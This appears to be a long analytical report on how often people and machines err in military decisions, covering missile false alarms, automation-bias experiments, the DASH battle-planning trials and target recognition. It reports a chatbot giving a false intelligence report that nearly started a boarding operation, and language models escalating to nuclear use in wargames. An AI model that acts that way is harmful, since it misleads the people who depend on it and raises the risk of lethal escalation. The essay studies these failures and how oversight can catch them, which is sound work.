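An officer who rejected every warning without looking at the screen would have been right in 1979, 1980 and 1983, and would have ended the June alert in much less than 33 minutes. Real attacks are so rare that almost any alarm will be false, so this officer would probably go on being right for decades, but would also miss every real attack. The historical record provides no way to tell this officer from a skilled one, because it includes no real attack that a skilled officer could have detected.

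There is also little evidence on false alarms. Nobody wrongly confirmed an attack in the four threat assessment conferences, but even if the four were independent, that result would be compatible with people wrongly confirming attacks up to 60% of the time.

Petrov's fame adds a further bias, because people remember him for rejecting a warning that turned out to be false. If the five missiles had been real and the start of a larger attack, the same decision on the same evidence would have been a disastrous miss. It is also unknown how many of his colleagues would have decided differently, since the clouds that caused the false warning lined up on only one officer's shift.

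Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real warning to be ignored. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that came after a stream of bad data, but did not answer the question. They had noticed "an air of confusion" on 3 June even after the officers had recognised the error.

Exercises could supply some of the missing evidence by showing officers a mix of simulated attacks and simulated faults and counting both missed attacks and false alarms. But the officers would usually know it was an exercise and expect far more attacks than on an ordinary night. A fully realistic test would have to be unannounced and include false satellite and radar data, which would remove the check that ended the alarm of November 1979.

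## People checking a machine's advice

The officers who rejected the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 could compare the computers' output with satellite and radar data. Many people who check a machine's advice have no second source of data, and some have only seconds to decide. The number of errors their check removes depends on how accurate the person and the machine each are and, often more, on whether they misjudge the same contacts.

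### Two judges

In a hypothetical case, a ship fires only if a crew member and a machine both call a contact hostile, and each wrongly calls 5% of harmless contacts hostile. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, both will call 0.25% of harmless contacts hostile (5% of 5%). If they always misjudge the same harmless contacts, the rate stays at 5%.

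Requiring the person and the machine to agree before a ship fires increases misses, because either can stop an attack. If each recognises 90% of hostile contacts and their errors are independent, both recognise only 81%, so misses rise from 10% to 19%. A ship that fired when either one identified a target would miss fewer hostile contacts but attack more harmless ones.

| Rule for firing | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, errors coincide | Misses, independent errors | Misses, errors coincide |
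|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Both must say "target" | 0.25% | 5% | 19% | 10% |
| Either is enough | 9.75% | 5% | 1% | 10% |

Most real pairs probably fall somewhere between the two extremes. If each judge has a false-alarm rate of p, and r is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), then when both must agree:

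combined false-alarm rate = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two judges each wrongly flag 5% of harmless contacts, and their errors have a modest correlation of 0.3, both will flag the same harmless contact 1.7% of the time, nearly seven times the rate for independent judges. Of the 9,990 harmless contacts in the earlier example, one judge would flag about 500, two independent judges would both flag about 25, and two judges with this correlation would both flag about 167. Anyone who claims that a human check will cut these errors twentyfold is assuming a correlation of zero, and should have measurements to support that assumption.

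When a person and a machine rely on the same evidence, faults in that evidence can mislead both. On the Gettysburg, for example, errors in the track labels would have affected both the crew and any software that relied on them. People's judgments also become less independent when they see the machine's answer before forming their own. Asking them to commit to an answer first may help, but it takes time.

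### A machine that can only forbid

It also matters whether the person or the machine decides first. In one scheme, a person chooses the target and the machine can only veto the attack. The Australian researchers Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz have argued for a version they call "minimally-just" AI, in which a weapon would recognise protected objects, such as an ambulance marked with a red cross, and block attacks on them.

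Suppose the person has the error rates above, and the machine blocks 90% of attacks on harmless objects but also 2% of attacks on real targets. If their errors are independent, false alarms drop from 5% to 0.5%, and misses rise from 10% to 11.8%. If the machine fails on exactly the harmless objects that the person mistakes for targets, false alarms stay at 5%. They can't rise above that unless the person becomes more careless because they expect the machine to stop any bad shot. If the machine still blocked 90% of mistaken attacks, the person's own false-alarm rate would have to exceed 50% before the pair produced more false alarms than the person originally did alone.

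The automatic IFF check before a missile launch on Aegis ships is a simple veto of this kind, and it shares the scheme's main weakness: a fault can disable it without anyone noticing. An enemy could also exploit the scheme by painting a red cross on a truck full of ammunition. And the scheme doesn't protect people and vehicles that carry no recognisable sign of being harmless, and these cases account for much of the difficulty.

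### Faces that disappear

Most experiments test the more common arrangement, in which a machine advises and a person decides. The person can then follow wrong advice (automation bias, which Hawley partly blamed for the Patriot shootdowns) or reject correct advice (algorithm aversion). In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the Vincennes as an example of aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification. But according to the 1988 inquiry, Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, so it gave the crew no such advice to reject.

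Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, measured both mistakes under time pressure. They recruited 129 Americans online and showed each of them 78 pairs of faces, asking whether the two photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw a face-recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The system had judged all 78 pairs correctly, so the researchers reversed its answer for six pairs that were relatively hard for it. The answers participants saw were therefore correct 92.3% of the time, and the researchers told them so.

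On average, participants were right 65.3% of the time before receiving the system's advice and 78.9% after. The advice helped most when time was shortest, adding about 15 percentage points when participants had 2 seconds and 12 when they had 10. But copying the system every time would have given 92.3% accuracy. Even the first answers that participants called "definitely" right were correct only 74% of the time, so on accuracy alone they should have always deferred to the system.

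When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its previous level at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. The system made only two errors at each time limit, and the difference between the limits was not statistically significant, so these results are only weak evidence that haste makes people more gullible. An earlier version by Hua and colleagues, with an easier set of faces, showed a similar pattern, but none of the effects they were looking for reached significance.

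The study's published counts allow a rough estimate of how well people told good advice from bad. Participants switched about half the time when they had been wrong and the system was right, and about 40% of the time when they had been right and the system was wrong, so they followed good advice only slightly more readily than bad. The study's design partly explains this, because the faces had gone by the time the advice appeared and participants could check it only against their memory. An air-defence operator can usually look at the track again, if there is time.

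The same counts show errors becoming less independent. Here is the estimated share of all 78 pairs on which the person and the system were both wrong:

| Situation | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| If their errors had been independent | 2.7% |
| Person's first answer, before the advice | about 4.3% |
| Person's final answer, after the advice | about 5.7% |
| If every system error had also misled the person | 7.7% |

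Before people saw the system's advice, they tended to misjudge the same pairs of faces as the system did, at least partly because the researchers had assigned the system's errors to hard pairs. Seeing the advice closed almost half of the remaining gap to complete overlap between their errors and the system's.

Wrong advice about where to look can do even more damage than a wrong label, because it may keep people from looking at the evidence, which a wrong label leaves in front of them. In a search experiment with augmented-reality displays, people made errors about 30% of the time when they searched unaided and about 92% of the time when the display marked the wrong location.

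### Cadets and unfamiliar aircraft

The study by Kahn and colleagues is closer to a military decision. In 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university. The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit, then identified ten more under limits of 10 or 7 seconds, with parts of the aircraft hidden. After most answers, they saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation would be right. They measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds,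 because in the harder ones a distinguishing feature was completely hidden and participants could not verify the advice.

Automation bias occurred in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice for the cadets and 9.0% for the public. About half of that advice was right, and so could not cause automation bias. In the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after a statistical model adjusted for differences between the groups. Even in some of those rounds, participants could not be misled, because their first answer was wrong and already agreed with the advice. If first answers were right as often as during practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), the rates among people who could have been misled were roughly 11% and 35%.

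| Denominator | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds with wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds with wrong AI advice and a correct first answer (rough estimate) | about 11% | about 35% |

The cadets did better on every count, but the study doesn't show why. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain it, but say they cannot prove it. In their model, neither a participant's background in AI nor their attitude to it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in nationality and in the year of the test. The public's practice score of 52% is another problem, because it is barely better than chance on a question with two possible answers. People who cannot do the task have little evidence of their own to go on, so accepting advice doesn't mean they are ignoring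 evidence.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was supposedly still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. Paying attention to testing is generally a good habit, but it could not have helped here because the supposedly tested advisers were wrong as often as those still in testing.

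Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. These figures probably overstate aversion, because they appear to include everyone who received correct advice and kept their first answer, even if that answer was already right. The public's percentage is based on 1,592 rounds, which is close to the number of easier rounds in which the public received any AI advice, correct or not (702 people × 5 rounds × 45%, or about 1,580). If half of that advice was correct, then the public "rejected" correct advice about 90% of the time, and in many of those rounds people had surely just agreed with it. The face-matching estimate, in which people kept a wrong answer about half the time when the system correctly contradicted them, is a better guide to aversion.

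Horowitz and Kahn's full survey, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, suggests that knowing a little about AI can be worse than knowing nothing about it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with somewhat more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so it provides little evidence about real experts.

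Neither the face-matching experiment nor the cadet study tested whether people fail to act because a machine has given no warning. This is the more dangerous form of automation bias for a warship whose software has not flagged an approaching missile.

### Facts or recommendations

What the machine tells people also affects how well they catch its errors. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, had 18 people play an officer who links sensors to weapons and choose which friendly unit should attack which enemy unit. They compared one aid that only organised the relevant information with three that recommended a decision in different ways. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

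Rovira and colleagues found that correct advice made people faster. At 80% reliability, wrong output reduced accuracy more with all three decision aids than with the information aid. At 60%, it harmed performance with both types of aid. They concluded that designers who cannot guarantee a fully reliable recommendation should give users information, or at least a way to inspect the raw data.

This seems right when the user has time to read the information. Someone with five seconds and forty contacts may not need a well-organised table, and will want to know which contact to worry about. The experiment was also small, and its aids were wrong far more often than a navy would accept in a weapon.

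### Why a reliable machine is hard to check

A more reliable aid makes fewer errors, but each one can be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

One reason people miss a system's errors is lack of practice. Participants in the face-matching experiment encountered a system error about once in every 13 pairs. An operator who handles 20 recommendations a day from a system that is right 99.9% of the time will encounter one about every 50 days, and may not recognise it. Checking the other 999 recommendations takes effort and finds nothing, so the operator learns to see checking as a waste of time. Hawley made a similar argument about Patriot crews. Designers could insert fake errors to keep people in practice, but they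 would have to make sure these were removed before anyone fired.

The checker's own mistakes are a further problem. Take a person who catches half of a machine's errors and wrongly overturns just 1% of its correct answers, which is far better than the people in the face-matching experiment managed. The effect on 10,000 answers depends on how good the machine is:

| Machine's error rate | Wrong answers before the check | Wrong answers after the check |
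|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 590 |
| 2% | 200 | 198 |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 105 |

The same person removes 41% of a poor machine's errors but multiplies a very good machine's errors by ten. When the machine's error rate is below about 2%, this person does more harm than good if all errors are equally bad, which they rarely are in war. A person who can only cancel attacks will prevent some fratricide but also cause some misses. A commander in quiet airspace might accept a hundred delayed shots to save five friendly aircraft, but under a missile attack the same delays could lose the ship.

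*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments across many fields. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, and combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something.

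That is an argument against routinely asking people to second-guess a machine that is much better than they are, but a weaker one for removing people altogether. Experimenters know how accurate the aid is and hold that accuracy constant, whereas a weapon's accuracy can collapse without warning if it encounters a new type of aircraft or a faulty transponder.

People catch some of these failures. In the face-matching experiment, participants whose first answer was right kept it about 60% of the time when the system contradicted them, and those who were most confident rarely changed it. By the rough estimate above, cadets whose first answer was correct resisted wrong advice about nine times in ten. Participants in both experiments had formed a view before the advice arrived, and the two Patriot crews who held their fire in 2003 had either extra time or a fresh reason for distrust. An operator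 who sees only a label and a countdown has no earlier judgment, extra time or fresh reason for distrust to draw on.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode on 18 September. It relied on anonymous sources, and *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) says there were four.

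Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays CNN's account of an analyst in US Special Operations Command who asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

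According to Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency that also summarised the CNN story, armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials only then looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and found the chatbot's mistake. The military called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

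Officials caught the error, but the analyst, who was best placed to check the chatbot's answer against the original intelligence, did not. The published accounts don't name those officials or explain what made them look again. The second use of AI probably made the error harder to catch. The report looked like a finished intelligence product, so officers who received it would have assumed that a trained person had weighed the evidence. Those who believed it added no independent judgement, however many there were, because they were all relying on the same chatbot's answer.

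The case gives no failure rate because nobody has published how many reports analysts wrote with AI that spring, how many were wrong, or how many errors went uncaught. CNN's sources said that AI fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies and that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. These are plausible impressions rather than measurements. Defense One (2026) reports research from the Wharton business school in which chatbot users relied on the machine's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

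It is also unclear what the ship was really carrying, and whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and have no common rule for verifying the tools' output. Outlook India reports that another source, familiar with current military policy, saw "no real guidance" on how human oversight of AI-assisted targeting is supposed to protect civilians and friendly troops.

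## Battle planning: the US Air Force's DASH experiments and wargames

In the advice experiments, people accepted or rejected a single answer, such as whether two photographs showed the same face. A battle plan has many parts that must fit together, and one bad part can make the whole plan unworkable. In 2025 the US Air Force compared software with military staff at this kind of planning in three trials called DASH. In the third, evaluators judged 97% of the best program's plans workable, against 48% of the plans people made. These figures are unusual because armed forces rarely publish failure rates for people and machines on the same task. The comparison is uneven, though, because it sets the best program against typical people, on problems the people had not trained for.

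### From a target to a plan

Air battle managers direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. If they are ordered to destroy an enemy radar, for example, they have to pick a weapon and an aircraft to carry it, then arrange whatever else the aircraft needs, such as a tanker, fighter escorts or jamming. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager who took part, describes needing one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. He says finding all of these together is "a very slow process".

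The Air Force divides this work up using a scheme called the Transformational Model. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model breaks command and control into 52 separate decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management. Each DASH trial (the letters stand for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) tested one of the 13:

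- **DASH 1, April 2025:** what forces could do about an object, such as attack, rescue or resupply it.
- **DASH 2, July 2025:** which available weapon or other means would do that best.
- **DASH 3, September 2025:** what else has to happen, and in what order, for that choice to work.

Each decision starts from the result of the previous one. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) describes the third as building "a web of events" that lets the main weapon do its job and leaves every participant in a sensible position afterwards. (A COA, or course of action, is the military term for such a plan.) A scorer can check much of a plan against the scenario, such as whether the bomber has enough fuel or whether the jamming starts before the bomber arrives. The scorer can therefore judge a plan unworkable without knowing the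 best plan.

### Equal error rates, many more errors

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an article from an Air Force public-affairs office, describes the first trial. Four companies and a team of military programmers built tools for US and Canadian battle managers. The battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new tools. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said that people with the tools decided seven times faster. The software responded to more than twice as many "dilemmas" as people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. Cannon said the software's errors were "on par with human error".

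The speed figure is for people using the tools, but the error figure is for the software, and Cannon did not say how often people made mistakes with its help. The people using the software had also just practised on a similar scenario, which could explain some of the gain in speed but is very unlikely to explain a sevenfold one.

If "on par" means that the same share of solutions was invalid, then three times as many valid solutions implies about three times as many invalid ones. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* describes the result as more decisions with no loss of quality. That is true of the average solution, but someone still has to find the additional invalid ones.

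The figures were much larger in DASH 2, which involved six companies and the military programmers. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the staff produced three in about 16 minutes (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The software therefore finished about 120 times faster, or about 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who by then directed the project, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster and produced thirty times as many solutions. The two officers were probably timing different parts of the work.

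The two officers' claims about accuracy also seemed to conflict, but both can be true. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* claims an improvement in its headline, but its text claims only that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Claude said, at about the same time, that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The official claim only compares the software with people. If people's plans often failed too, the software could match them and still produce many plans that would not work. Neither officer gave the human error rate, so there is no way to tell how accurate the software was.

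In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude's example of a bad plan relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones because the weapon and the target each look reasonable, and the mistake shows only when they are considered together with the weather.

The only validity figures from DASH 2 are for one company's tool. Ohlund said that fixing one algorithm would have raised the tool's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. That one flaw therefore caused roughly two-thirds or more of the tool's invalid recommendations.

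Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of those 300 would be bad, and their errors would be related. For example, if the software ignores cloud, every infrared option may fail on the same cloudy day. A list of 300 options therefore gives much less protection than 300 independent attempts would.

Ohlund said the tools also ranked their options according to the commander's intentions. Hurried crews would presumably look only at the first few, so it would be more useful to know how often the top-ranked option works. The Air Force has not published that figure.

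### DASH 3 and the luck of the winner

In DASH 3, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce full plans. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took around 19 minutes, and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software produced plans in less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97%. The failure rate was therefore 52% for people and 3% for the best tool, a seventeenfold difference.

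The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48% figure appears to cover all the people. Henley counts seven teams, again including the military programmers, but does not give scores for the other six.

Picking the highest of several scores exaggerates ability, because the highest score usually reflects luck as well as ability. If seven tools each have an 85% chance of producing a valid plan and each attempts 20 problems, some will get 16 right and others 18 or 19 by chance. The probability that any one tool gets no more than 18 right is 82.4%, so the probability that all seven do is 0.824 to the seventh power, or about 26%. In the other 74% of such trials, at least one tool scores 95% or 100%.

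| True validity of all seven tools | Problems per tool | Top score, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20 | 95% |
| 85% | 200 | 88% |
| 48% | 20 | 63% |

The first row shows that a tool can score about 95% even when no tool in the comparison would average above 85% in the long run. A longer test reduces this exaggeration, as the second row shows, and retesting the winner on new problems would too.

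However, luck alone cannot explain the DASH 3 result. If the tools were no better than the people, as the last row assumes, the winner would have averaged 63%, far short of 97%. By the same calculation, the best of seven human crews would also have averaged 63%, so comparing the best tool with the best crew might have narrowed the gap considerably without closing it.

The Air Force has not published the number of plans behind either percentage, but the percentages imply minimums. If 97% is a rounded share of plans, the tool must have produced at least 29, because one failure in 28 would round to 96%. Similarly, 48% requires at least 21 human plans. If those minimums were the actual numbers and each plan were an independent trial, the results would be compatible with a long-run success rate as low as 82% for the tool and as high as 70% for the people. The plans probably were not independent,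 since one weak crew or one software fault can spoil many of them. The best tool very likely did outperform these people on these problems, but nobody outside the project can say by how much.

### Unfamiliar problems and tidy data

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators "outside of their comfort zone". The operators had an hour for problems that included investigating an odd electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel, as well as ordinary airstrikes. Most had trained only in air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew.

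The problems were new to the software as well as to the people, and both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included statistics on missiles and jammers. Real planners may also face weapons they do not know. After DASH 2, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he did not have the training to make full use of other services' systems. So 48% may be a fair estimate for air battle managers who suddenly have to plan for the Navy and Space Force as well, but it is a poor one for a headquarters that can ask a naval officer or a specialist in electronic warfare.

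The winning tool, unlike the people, received briefing documents that its developers had prepared for it. They had "normalized all the data", corrected the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form the software could use. They did this work before the clock started, so the tool's time of less than a minute does not include it. An armed force could reasonably prepare a table of missile ranges in advance, but not a report that arrives mid-battle in a format nobody expected.

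Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH 2 was one that failed to allow for cloud. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing a closed airfield or a delay. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that his team saw no "hallucinations", meaning invented or irrelevant output, but choosing a real weapon that was wrong for the weather would not necessarily count as one.

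The scoring is also hard to assess because the Air Force has not published its rules for calling a plan viable, or said whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, said that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Whether such a plan counted as viable would depend on how strict the scorer was.

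The denominator seems to be the number of plans rather than the number of problems, which could favour a machine that produces many plans. For example, a tool might produce 100 valid plans for each of ten easy problems and one invalid plan for each of ten hard ones. Of its 1,010 plans, 99% would be valid, but it would have solved only half the problems. A crew that produced one valid plan for each of 15 problems and one invalid plan for each of the other five would score 75%, yet be more useful. There is no evidence that the winning tool behaved like this, but we can't rule it out from the published percentage.

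Viability is also a low standard, because a feasible plan can still waste scarce missiles or expose a tanker for little gain. In its 2024 notice, the Air Force Research Laboratory wanted software to describe the usefulness, cost and risk of each option, but the published DASH 3 results compare only time and validity.

### What the software was good at

These objections reduce the gap between 97% and 48%, but the result is still meaningful. Ohlund said that people were often overwhelmed by the new information and forgot or misremembered it under pressure, whereas "the computer does not forget". This could plausibly explain a large difference, because a plan that combines a dozen ranges, speeds and fuel loads fails if one of them is wrong. If a planner got each of 12 independent figures right 95% of the time, all 12 would be right in 54% of plans, compared with 96% of plans if each figure were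 right 99.7% of the time.

The result supports using such software to draft plans from a fixed, well-prepared dataset when time is very short. It is weaker evidence for letting the software choose a plan. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use and described them as parts of a larger command system in which people would still make the final decisions.

The most useful figure for that purpose would be the validity of the plans that people chose or corrected with the software's help, which the trial was supposed to examine. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), the call for companies to take part in DASH 3, includes questions about how accurate the human-machine team's decisions are and how many decision opportunities it misses. The public results instead give separate percentages for people and the best machine.

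Software that finishes in less than a minute would leave a crew about 18 of their 19 minutes for checking. It is uncertain whether checking would help, because in the pooled experiments people often made results worse when they were added to an AI that outperformed them. But checking a plan against 20 pages of data may be much easier than writing one from those pages. A trial could settle this by giving some crews software plans that contain a few errors and counting how many of the errors reach the commander.

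### From one decision to three

DASH 3 tested one decision out of 13, and errors can accumulate along the chain. If each decision were right 97% of the time, and errors were independent and went uncaught, all 13 would be right about 67% of the time. The DASH 3 task begins with a weapon already matched to a target. If that match is right 90% of the time, as one company in DASH 2 hoped to achieve, and the plan built on it is valid 97% of the time, about 87% of the final plans are sound. If the match is right 70% of the time, about 68% are sound. Later steps could catch some earlier mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative.

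In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger trial, called MASH, that linked tools for all three DASH decisions in a chain. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the software it could complete five or six in the same time, though the team had also had a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund reported faster decisions but gave no error rate, and said that the analysis was still under way.

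Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* adds that the volume and quality of the submitted plans rose remarkably during MASH's second week. The operators tested the software's reasoning while its developers sat directly behind them and made changes. Although this is a sensible way to improve a tool, it is a poor way to measure its performance, because the developers can tailor it to the particular operators and problems in the experiment.

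The published results of the latest trial, held in July 2026, again contain no figures for errors or valid plans. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured the battle managers' work as they did it, with and without the companies' tools, so the Air Force may have the data. As of early October 2026, the 97% and 48% from DASH 3 are the only pair of validity rates for people and machines published from the series.

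The next pair of failure rates may be harder to calculate. Ohlund said that the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer". Scorers will still be able to check whether a plan gets fuel and timing right, but they may disagree about whether it was worth carrying out.

### Wargames without a right answer

Researchers face that difficulty in full when they ask language models, the technology behind chatbots, to choose a country's moves in a simulated international crisis. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario".

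Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises the comparison more strongly, saying that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The quoted "can be" is safer because the result may depend on the model and the situation.

"More aggressive" describes a difference in behaviour, which is a failure only if the experts' restraint was right. A firm response might deter an opponent or start a war, and the game cannot show which, because its designers decided how the opponent would react. Like the threat ratings given by the Navy's air-defence staff, the experts' choices cannot be treated as known correct answers.

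A newer study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compared the choices of six language models with human results from four crisis simulations based on real events. Over several rounds, the models picked actions from a list and justified each choice. The researchers compared how often the models chose the same actions as people, how severe the chosen actions were, and what kinds of argument the models gave. The models' choices resembled those of people in the opening rounds but diverged as the games went on, with most of the difference appearing after the first round.

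Solopova and colleagues also found that the models' stated reasons for their choices were mainly stability, cooperation and reducing risk, with little reasoning about what an adversary might do. This seems inconsistent with the aggression in the 2024 comparison, but the studies used different games, and a model can give a peaceful reason for a harsh action. Neither study supports a general claim that language models are more warlike than people.

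Some of the most alarming results come from games that only models played. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, which used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash and ran to more than 300 turns in all, every model readily used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which eight model-run countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict, over two simulated weeks. The crises escalated at first with every model, and no model de-escalated over the course of a game. Because no people played the same games, it is unclear how much of this comes from the models and how much from the rules. People may also use nuclear weapons more freely in a game than in a real crisis, because nobody dies.

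These games concern choices that leaders make over days, so they provide little evidence about decisions made in seconds. They can still reveal one kind of error, inconsistency, even when there is no agreed right answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* examines whether the cultural associations of a particular language can make a model more restrained. If a model recommends a strike when a crisis is described in English but advises against it when given the same facts in Japanese, at least one of the recommendations must be wrong. Researchers could measure how often this happens with models and with bilingual officers given the same pairs of questions. A low rate of inconsistency would not show good judgement, because a model that always recommended a strike would have a rate of zero.

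## Recognising targets in images, from analysts' screens to attack drones

Researchers can score people and software against the same correct answers in image recognition, because a photograph either shows a tank or it doesn't, whereas a simulated crisis may have no right answer. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American soldiers identified tanks correctly about 84% of the time, while the software of Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding targets with AI, managed about 60%. Those figures are now old, and they cover only whether the software recognised an object. Whether a weapon then hits the object and whether anyone should have attacked it have their own failure rates.

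### How software recognises a tank

An image classifier is a program that turns the brightness values in a picture into a score for each type of object on a fixed list. Engineers train it on pictures that people have labelled. Whenever the program scores the wrong type too highly, the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's settings. Over many pictures, the program comes to rely on whatever patterns separate the labels, without anyone writing rules about features such as gun barrels or tracks. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, puts the number of accurately labelled images needed to train a single algorithm at around 10,000. To search a large satellite photograph, a detector scores many small parts of it and draws a box around each part that passes a threshold.

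Most classifiers convert their scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual formula is:

confidence in "tank" = e^(tank score) ÷ sum of e^(score) for every type on the list

where e is about 2.718. If an object scores 5 as a tank, 2 as a truck and 1 as a tractor, the confidence in "tank" is 94%. Now take an object that resembles nothing on the list and scores 2, −1 and −2. The confidence in "tank" is still 94%, because only the differences between the scores matter. A high percentage can mean that the object looks very like a tank, or just that it looks even less like a truck or a tractor.

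Engineers call a confidence score calibrated if, for example, objects given a 90% score for "tank" are tanks 90% of the time. They can check this on labelled images and correct the scores, but the correction holds only while the images and the base rate of tanks stay similar. Suppose half the vehicles in the test images were tanks. A calibrated score of 90% would then be nine times as likely for a tank as for another vehicle. In a region where one vehicle in 1,000 is a tank, a vehicle with the same score would have less than a 1% chance of being one.

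### MSTAR and the length of a shadow

In the 1990s, American military researchers built tests around changing conditions. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory ran a programme called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which collected radar images of tanks and other vehicles from the air. In the standard test, software is trained on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal, and then has to name vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees. The researchers called such small differences standard operating conditions. Under extended operating conditions, the test images differ more from the training images. The radar may point 30 or 45 degrees below the horizontal, for instance, or the vehicle may be a different version or have its turret turned.

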